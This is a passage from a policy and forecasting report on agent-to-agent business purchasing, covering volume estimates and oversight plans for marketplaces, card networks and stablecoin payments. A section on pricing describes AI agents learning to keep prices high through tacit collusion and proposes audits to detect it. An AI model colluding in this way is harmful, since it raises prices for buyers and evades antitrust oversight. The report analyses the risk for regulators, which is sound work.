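The comparison row is higher mainly because it starts from ten times as much trade. It could still be too low, because a hub that already sends or receives billions of dollars of orders by EDI could hand them to agents within a few months, without the trade having to double steadily.

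### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and recalculates the 32% for hub-led trade by 2035.

| Input | Value used | Less favourable | Result | More favourable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times, as a multiple of the precedents' | 0.4 | 0.8 | 8% | 0.2 | 56% |
| Trade a year now | $100 million | $10 million | 23% | $1 billion | 46% |
| Chance of catching on | 70% | 50% | 23% | 85% | 39% |
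| Chance of cover | 90% | 70% | 25% | 100% | 36% |
| Weight on time since launch | 25% | None | 28% | 50% | 37% |
| Threshold | $88 billion | $115 billion | 31% | $30 billion | 38% |

The speed of growth affects the estimate far more than any other factor. If agents didn't shorten the precedents' times or improve the odds, the estimate would be 3%. Most of the 32% therefore comes from the argument that cheap connections and rapid AI progress make trade spread two and a half times as fast. Raising the multiplier on the precedents' times from 0.4 to 0.5, to allow for overlap between those two adjustments, cuts the estimate to 23%.

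The exact threshold matters much less than the estimate of today's volume. The $30 billion alternative comes from narrower measures of e-commerce. EMARKETER's *B2B Ecommerce Site Sales Will Surpass $3 Trillion by 2028* (2025) counts only physical products sold through websites, and Forrester's *US B2B E-Commerce Will Reach $3 Trillion By 2027* treats EDI separately. Using either would reduce the number of doublings needed by about one and a half, whereas a tenfold error in today's volume adds or removes more than three. A survey of what firms' agents now buy would therefore improve the forecast far more than better e-commerce statistics would.

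### Published projections

The consultancies McKinsey (*The agentic commerce opportunity*) and Bain (in a chart), the technology-research firm Gartner (in a 2025 list of predictions) and the investment bank Morgan Stanley (*Here Come the Shopping Bots*) have published much larger numbers. All four expect agents to handle hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars within a few years.

| Source | Projection | What it counts | What the company sells |
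|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Up to $1 trillion in the US and $3–5 trillion worldwide by 2030 | Revenue that agents "orchestrate"; the US figure covers consumer retail | Advice to companies |
| Morgan Stanley | $190–385 billion in the US by 2030 | Consumers' online spending through shopping agents | Investment research, trading and banking |
| Bain | $300–500 billion in the US by 2030 | Purchases that agents start, influence or complete | Advice to companies |
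| Gartner | Over $15 trillion by 2028 | B2B buying with an AI agent as intermediary | Technology research and advice |

All three American retail projections could come true without any purchase counting towards the forecast question, because the buyers are consumers. The projections' definitions are also loose. Bain's, for example, could include a vacuum cleaner that a shopper buys after the retailer's own assistant recommends it. The projections range from $190 billion to $1 trillion, and differing definitions probably explain as much of that gap as differing expectations.

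Gartner's projection is the only one about trade between firms, and it is about 170 times the $88 billion threshold. Gartner also expects agents to take part in 90% of B2B buying, which implies a total market of about $16.7 trillion. That is only a little more than the $15.12 trillion that American manufacturers and distributors sold in 2025, and it is too small for the whole world. UNCTAD put e-commerce sales in 43 economies at almost $27 trillion in 2022, most of them to other businesses and organisations. The percentage and the dollar figure are hard to reconcile unless Gartner has a narrower market in mind.

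An agent that compares prices for a purchasing manager, who then places the order, can also count as an "intermediary", and that use could become common by 2028. But 90% in two years would be extraordinary when only a quarter of American businesses use AI. Gartner's forecast for B2B marketplaces in 2005 was also extraordinary, exceeding everything US manufacturers and wholesalers sold.

All four companies have clients who might invest in agent commerce or pay for help with it, so the companies benefit from large projections. This is a reason to check what the projections include, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

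### Common errors

Counts of announced partners and registered agents are misleading because they don't measure how much agents buy. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026), but a partner can be in production even if its agents make few purchases. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, from a little-known tracking site, lists 1.68 million registered agents, of which only 12% have a readable description. It puts all payments between agents at $1.0 million, or about 60 cents per registration.

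**Counting test traffic.** A filter built by the data firm Artemis classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Four Pillars. *Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial* (Vaughn, 2026) cites a headline volume of $24 million in 30 days, but TRM found only $52.7 million in about sixteen months, before any filtering. A forecaster who annualized the $24 million without adjusting it would start from $292 million a year, need 8.2 doublings instead of 15.9, and put the chance of viable trade without a scheme by 2035 at 5.7% instead of 1.5%.

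Filtering can also exclude real sales. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) traces $32,900 in 30 days to sellers in its catalogue, compared with another tracker's total of $1.24 million. The $32,900 is a minimum because the catalogue may omit real sellers.

**Payment counts are a poor guide to growth in the money spent.** *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites Chainalysis data showing that the running total of x402 payments on the Base blockchain grew from roughly 1,500 to over 138 million in about fifteen months. The total doubled about every 27 days, and if trade without a scheme grew at that pace, it would pass $88 billion in little more than a year. But a cumulative total can't fall, and this one started from almost nothing. More than 87% of the payments were also for less than 10 cents.

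About 90% of the active accounts that Chainalysis examined received more money within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. This suggests that developers increasingly use agents for ongoing work, not just trials.

Adding consumer purchases to the starting volume would make the forecast question look much closer to being met than it is. Alipay's 120 million agent transactions show that people will order food and drink through a chatbot, but not that a factory will let an agent choose a new supplier.

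### Signs to watch

New evidence should change the odds, using the same method as the adjustments for agents. The sizes below are judgements.

| Sign | Threshold | Change to the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Business purchases by agents on a card network, without approval | A network reports over $100 million for 2027 | Scheme-based × 3 |
| Spending limits | By the end of 2027, a large business marketplace lets agents spend $5,000 an order without approval | Hub-led × 1.5 |
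| Insurance | By the end of 2027, someone publishes a price for covering orders that an agent had no authority to place | Scheme-based × 1.5; without a scheme × 2 |
| Agents' spending over x402, by TRM's strict test | Over $1 million a month for three months | Without a scheme × 3 |
| | Under $20,000 a month at the end of 2027 | Without a scheme ÷ 2 |
| Delegation to agents | By the end of 2028, a representative survey finds that 5% of US firms let agents buy from new suppliers without approval | Hub-led and scheme-based × 2 |
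| | The same survey finds under 1% | Hub-led and scheme-based ÷ 2 |
| Fraud and disputes | Over 1.5% of agents' card purchases for two quarters running | Scheme-based ÷ 2 |

If a large marketplace raised its limit to $5,000, the estimate for hub-led trade by 2035 would rise from 32% to 41%. An estimate of 32% is odds of 0.47 to 1, and multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 0.71 to 1, or 41%. If Visa reported $100 million of qualifying purchases for 2027, the estimate for scheme-based trade by 2035 would rise from 15% to 35%.

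Anyone can track part of the x402 row with public data. Dune's *Agentic payments* describes a dataset that lists each x402 or Machine Payments Protocol payment that settles on a blockchain, though a forecaster would still have to separate payments made by agents from those made by scripts. The survey would be more valuable because it would cover purchases that firms settle by card, bank transfer or invoice.

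Some of these signs would probably appear together. For instance, if agents' card purchases pass $100 million in 2027, more firms are likely to report delegating in a survey the next year. A forecaster who sees both signs should apply only the larger revision to avoid counting the same growth twice.

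## Planning oversight for each form the trade may take

A regulator planning oversight of agent commerce needs to know who keeps the record of a purchase and who can shut out a dishonest trader. The answers depend on the form the trade takes. Regulators can therefore use the signs that should change a forecast to decide which rules to prepare, and when.

### One fraudulent order, three outcomes

Suppose ABC's purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to $5,000 per order. It finds a new supplier with a convincing listing for bearings, pays $4,000 in advance and receives nothing. The supplier takes the same amount from 49 other firms that week and collects $200,000 in total.

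| | Hub-led (an online marketplace) | Scheme-based (a card network) | Without a scheme (a stablecoin payment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices | ABC, then the marketplace | ABC, then the supplier's acquirer | ABC |
| Who can stop the supplier | The marketplace | The acquirer, or the network if the acquirer fails to act | Nobody directly |
| Who pays | The supplier, then the marketplace if it guarantees orders | The supplier, then its acquirer | ABC |
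| What evidence remains | The marketplace's copy of the listing, messages and payment | The banks' payment and dispute records, plus any signed mandate | The payment on a blockchain and ABC's own logs |

One missing order could be an innocent delay, but 50 missing orders from the same supplier are strong evidence of fraud. A marketplace receives all 50 complaints, and if the buyers paid by card, the supplier's acquirer receives all 50 chargebacks. Each buyer who pays in stablecoins knows only about their own loss, and the supplier can give every buyer a different blockchain address. The company that issues a stablecoin can sometimes freeze stolen tokens, but the supplier may have exchanged them before anyone complains.

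### Starting with the hubs

In hub-led trade, a few large companies hold the records, so a regulator can begin by supervising them. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose three levels of oversight that a marketplace could adopt. First, automated monitors watch all trades and flag suspicious ones. Second, another automated system can freeze an account or a payment while it gathers evidence. Third, people decide only the most complex, unusual or costly cases.

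In the bearings fraud, the monitors would flag the missing deliveries, the second system would freeze what remained of the $200,000, and a person would decide on refunds. Tomašev and colleagues want the first two levels automated because agents can act faster than people can review their actions. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden stock-market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading.

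A marketplace can also freeze the wrong account. An honest supplier that loses access to its money for a month might be unable to pay its staff, so the marketplace should have to give reasons and hear appeals quickly. This is a particular concern with hubs because they write the rules, judge disputes and sometimes compete with the firms they judge. Amazon, for example, has been testing its own shopping agent while blocking Meta's.

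### How the FTC judged B2B exchanges

American regulators considered similar conflicts of interest when large firms began to set up B2B exchanges. In *Entering the 21st Century* (2000), FTC staff drew on a workshop with 65 panelists and concluded that ordinary antitrust analysis could deal with exchanges. They also thought well-written operating rules could prevent many of the problems. Their four main concerns all have equivalents in agent commerce.

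| Concern | What the FTC staff would examine | Equivalent with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Whether competitors learn each other's sensitive data, especially future prices | One company's agents set prices for several rivals |
| Joint buying | Whether the group buys enough to push prices down by buying less | One company's agents place orders for many buyers |
| Exclusion | Whether rivals can trade as well elsewhere, and whether there is a good reason to exclude them | A marketplace admits only its own agent |
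| Exclusivity | Whether enough business remains for other exchanges | A marketplace gives discounts to firms whose agents buy nowhere else |

Joint buying is often harmless. If ten firms combine their orders and the supplier can send one full truck instead of ten nearly empty ones, the lower price reflects a real saving. The FTC staff worried about groups so large that they could force the price down by cutting their orders from, say, 1,000 units to 800.

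The staff also said an exchange deserved closer attention if its owners had a large share of the market, if it restricted their trading elsewhere, or if it worked poorly with other exchanges. A regulator could apply these three criteria to an agent platform without new laws.

Covisint, the carmakers' exchange, was the only one the FTC had reviewed by then. The agency had investigated whether forming it would break section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. On 11 September 2000 the FTC (2000) closed the case without approving the venture. Covisint was not yet operating and had no bylaws, operating rules or terms of access, but it represented so much of the car industry that the agency could not rule out later harm to competition, so it reserved the right to act.

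IndustryWeek's *Covisint Gets FTC Nod* suggested questions the FTC's review might have covered, such as whether a firm in the car industry would have to join Covisint to compete. Nobody could have answered that before the exchange opened. Covisint later became mainly a messaging service, so we can't tell from its history whether the FTC was right to wait.

A review at launch would be even less informative for an agent platform, which can change its terms of access overnight with a software update. A regulator would need dated copies of those terms and a record of which agents the platform refused and why.

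### When agents set the prices

The FTC staff's analysis of collusion began with agreements to share information. One remedy they discussed was a firewall inside the exchange that stops members from seeing each other's data. But pricing agents might keep prices high without any agreement or private data.

Suppose two suppliers sell identical pumps that cost $80 each to make. Each supplier sells 100 a day at $100 and earns $2,000. If one cuts its price to $95 and wins all the other's customers, it earns $3,000 a day until the rival responds. But if the rival's agent matches the cut within a second, the first supplier still sells only 100 pumps a day and earns $1,500. Both agents could learn to leave the price at $100 just by watching each other's public prices.

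*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats collusion as one of the main risks from groups of agents, alongside conflict and miscoordination. One of its examples is algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations. Petrol prices are easy to coordinate because every station sells nearly the same product and displays its price. Suppliers of custom parts, who quote privately, would find it harder to follow each other's prices.

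American law generally bans agreements to fix prices, but not similar prices that firms reach independently. If agents keep prices high on their own, an authority may find the harm but no agreement to prosecute. It could still obtain an agent's instructions and price history, then run the agent against a simulated rival that cuts its price. An instruction to punish discounters or communication between the agents would be useful evidence.

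Researchers are developing such audits. *Colosseum* (2026) covers collusion in systems whose agents are supposed to cooperate, which is a different problem from collusion among rival sellers, who are supposed to compete.

### Security as a reason to refuse agents

A hub operator that excludes other companies' agents may want to protect its own business, but it may also have a sound security reason. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post from November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a growing number of attacks by people using AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the increase began in September.

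The attackers use software designed to test an organisation's defences, often with cheap open models. According to the NCSC, the software exploits known kinds of weakness, but works faster than people, searches exhaustively and costs little to run. An attacker can now find in minutes an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

A supplier that opens an API to unknown agents has to distinguish shoppers from attackers, and both may send many requests quickly. Refusing all unknown agents is a crude defence because attackers will try to get in anyway. The NCSC found that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that the attackers' current tools are easy to detect. But a small supplier that expects few orders from agents loses little by refusing them, so the attacks could slow trade between strangers even if they rarely succeed.

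*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests a less drastic response, which is to give agents a separate channel. The supplier could close that channel during an attack while people continue to order through the website. The channel helps only if agents use it, so the paper suggests attracting them with faster responses or higher request limits.

Separate channels would also help a regulator test a hub's motives. If Amazon blocks an outside agent for security reasons, it should be able to state its conditions for admitting that agent and show that its own agent meets them. A hub that can't state any conditions is more likely to be protecting its market.

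### Overseeing a scheme's rulebook

No single company in a card network holds the complete record of a purchase, but the network's rules bind every member. Oversight of scheme-based trade should therefore focus on the scheme's rules for admission, losses, records and expulsion.

For admission, Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which means verifying a person's or company's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. ABC's bank already knows who ABC is, so a card network would mainly have to link that identity to ABC's agent. An intermediary could keep ABC's name private but release it for a legal claim, much as internet providers can identify customers in criminal investigations.

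Chan and colleagues also suggest certificates that state facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without a person's approval. They warn that certifiers can be careless. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which they cite, found that TRUSTe-certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Alibaba's Gold Supplier badge had a similar weakness. A network could give certifiers a stronger reason to check by making them pay part of any loss caused by a skipped check.

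The rules on losses need the most work. Card rules already cover non-delivery, so ABC should recover its $4,000. Recovery is less certain if the bearings arrive but the supplier's misleading text led the agent to choose the wrong grade. Chan and colleagues call for "rollbacks", ways to undo an agent's actions, but note that easy refunds would weaken ABC's incentive to supervise its agent. Frequent reversals would also make it harder for suppliers to predict demand. Insurance-style terms could limit both problems. With a 10% deductible, for example, ABC would bear $400 of a $4,000 loss.

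A bad purchase may involve several developers' agents, with one finding the supplier, another negotiating and a third paying. Tomašev and colleagues recommend treating such a group as a single accountable entity, as the law treats a company. ABC would then not have to prove which agent failed, but a group of programs has no money of its own, so someone else would still have to pay. A network can settle that more simply by naming the member that pays first and letting it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

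Deciding whether text was misleading requires the text itself. AP2 doesn't preserve the listing and messages behind an order, so the network's rules should require both sides to save them. If the two copies of the listing differ, the supplier's digital signature would show which one is genuine.

Expulsion works only if the network recognises a supplier that returns under another name. The network should record who controls each company and check whether any of them ran a company it has expelled. An honest firm expelled by mistake also needs a way to appeal, since losing access to a large card network could put it out of business.

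### Building identity, tracing and redress first

In trade without a scheme, nobody has to check traders, keep shared records or refund a loss. Tools for doing these things must exist before a regulator can supervise their use.

Tomašev and colleagues describe portable digital credentials for agents. A marketplace might sign a statement that a supplier has completed 500 orders. The supplier's agent would present it to ABC's agent, which would verify the signature before paying. The marketplace could later revoke the credential. ABC would still have to trust the marketplace, and a new but honest supplier would have no credentials to show.

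An agent also needs an identifier, and Tomašev and colleagues favour one that its owner controls without a central authority. Owners can create such identifiers freely, even for a single task, so the fake bearings supplier could use a new one for each victim. ABC's agent should therefore give little weight to an identifier without credentials.

Credentials could reveal more than a firm wants to share. A zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could help. ABC could prove that it has $4,000 to spend without disclosing its whole budget. A supplier that knew the whole budget might raise the price.

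If an agent answered ABC's questions on the fake supplier's behalf, investigators might be able to trace its owner. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a method in which an investigator plants a "canary", a distinctive piece of content, where the agent will read it. The company that provides the agent then searches its records for the canary and finds the customer's account. The method doesn't require agents to register in advance.

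In tests on real agents, canaries made of specific words worked almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide. Canaries based on meaning still worked after rewording, and owners who filtered them out made their agents worse at their tasks. But the method depends on a provider with records to search, so it doesn't work on a criminal who runs an open model on a private computer.

Chan and colleagues propose a shared system where people and agents can report incidents. It could connect the 50 bearings complaints, as a marketplace does now, but the supplier could flood it with false reports. Requiring reporters to prove their identity would make that harder.

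Unlike these tools, escrow could return ABC's money. Chan and colleagues note that a program on a blockchain can hold a payment until both sides meet agreed conditions. This suits a digital service if software can confirm that it was delivered. For bearings, a person or company that both the buyer and supplier trust has to confirm that the right parts arrived, and that person or company becomes the start of a scheme.

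Chan and colleagues argue that agent identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas tools for stopping an agent or undoing its actions help even if few firms adopt them. ABC can therefore protect itself now by limiting advance payments to new suppliers, but credentials and shared reports will become useful only when many firms use them.

Tomašev and colleagues raise the possibility that governments could make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents, which would in effect turn trade without a scheme into a compulsory scheme. That would heavily burden a form of trade that has only a 1.5% chance of being viable by 2035. Their proposal for regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out agent markets on a small scale under supervision, is more proportionate.

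### What governments have published

The United States has begun with standards. NIST said in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that it wanted agents to be secure and to work with each other's systems. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. NIST has since published a series of posts on identity, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). All three forms of trade need this work, because a hub, a card network and an unknown supplier each have to know whose agent they are dealing with.

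*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, including keeping evidence, coordinating with the parties affected and notifying the government. It is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but it may also apply to firms that use them.

The advice defines an incident as a significant action that breaks the operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. If ABC's agent ignored its $5,000 limit and spent $50,000 unprompted, that could qualify. The bearings fraud wouldn't qualify, because the agent stayed within its limit. A reporting system for commerce would need a broader definition.

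Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, has published more detailed advice for firms that use agents, and revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends traceable identities, limits on what each agent can access, logs of its actions, and human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as payments above a set amount.

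IMDA also suggests monitoring how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. A manager who approves every order within seconds probably isn't checking them. The forecast question excludes orders that a person approves, so firms that follow IMDA's advice on large payments will make fewer purchases that count. Careful oversight could therefore delay a "yes" even while agents handle more of the purchasing.

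The NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have warned firms against giving agents overly broad access. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, they also noted that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions. For ABC, limiting access would mean giving the purchasing agent its own small payment account instead of access to the firm's main one.

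The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and Chan and colleagues suggest that agent identifiers could help companies do this. But when ABC's agent buys from a supplier's agent, there may be no person on either side to tell. The EU's Digital Markets Act has encouraged large platforms to work with competing services, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to the systems that agents rely on.

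### Whether early rules would protect incumbents

Large companies can usually afford to comply with new rules more easily than small ones. A compulsory audit that costs $100,000 a year is 0.01% of revenue for a platform with $1 billion in sales but 10% for a start-up with $1 million. Large companies can also influence the rules. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to take part early in NIST's work because doing so might let them shape the standards before regulators and purchasers began to rely on them. If only approved agents may trade, the companies that design the approval process could use it to keep out competitors.

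Incumbents can also entrench themselves when there are no rules. Chan and colleagues warn that a dominant developer could make its system for rating agents incompatible with others. Just as a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google, a supplier with 5,000 good ratings on one agent platform might have to start again on another. Tomašev and colleagues recommend open standards for this reason.

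Bad designs are also hard to replace once everyone depends on them. In 2008 an internet provider trying to block YouTube in Pakistan accidentally took it offline worldwide, because the protocol that directs internet traffic doesn't verify the routes that providers announce. Chan and colleagues point out that a version that does verify them has spread slowly, partly because no network gains much by switching until many others have.

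The argument about incumbents is therefore persuasive against compulsory licences for every agent, which would burden small firms to prevent losses that are still tiny. It is much weaker against duties only on large hubs and networks, such as publishing their terms of access and letting suppliers take their ratings elsewhere. Those duties place no burden on new companies and make it easier for them to compete. An open standard can still favour the companies that had the time to write it, but standards bodies can reduce that risk by paying small firms to take part.

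### When each measure should begin

Regulators can tie most of these measures to the signs that forecasters watch.

| Sign | Measure it should trigger |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted attacks on firms increase (already happening) | Suppliers that accept agents give them a separate channel |
| A large business marketplace lets agents spend $5,000 an order without approval, or a large buyer hands its EDI orders to agents | Large hubs keep records of agents' orders, publish their terms of access and explain refusals |
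| A survey finds that 5% of US firms let agents buy from new suppliers without approval | Antitrust authorities examine companies whose agents price or buy for several competitors |
| A card network reports over $100 million of business purchases by agents for 2027 | Networks set rules for misled agents and publish agents' dispute rates separately |
| Fraud and disputes exceed 1.5% of agents' card purchases for two quarters running | Acquirers recheck the suppliers responsible and hold back some of their takings |
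| An insurer publishes a price for orders an agent had no authority to place | Regulators check what the policy excludes and collect figures on claims |
| Agents spend over $1 million a month through x402 for three months, by TRM's strict test | Governments fund trials of tracing, shared incident reports and escrow |
| The same spending is under $20,000 a month at the end of 2027 | Tracing remains a research project |

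Work on standards for identity and records shouldn't wait for any of these signs. If agents' card purchases reached $100 million a year and then doubled every six months, as in the forecast's fast case, they would pass $88 billion a year in about five years. American transport firms took seven years after forming a standards committee to produce their first EDI standards.

Without a scheme, spending that started at $1 million a month and grew at the same rate would reach the threshold in a little over six years. That would leave time to restart failed trials, although fraud would already be hurting individual firms.

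Regulators could get much less warning with hubs, because a large buyer could switch its existing EDI orders to agents within months. A faulty agent could then send wrong orders to thousands of suppliers. Regulators should therefore have the record-keeping duty ready before the sign appears. This is feasible because large hubs already store most of the data.
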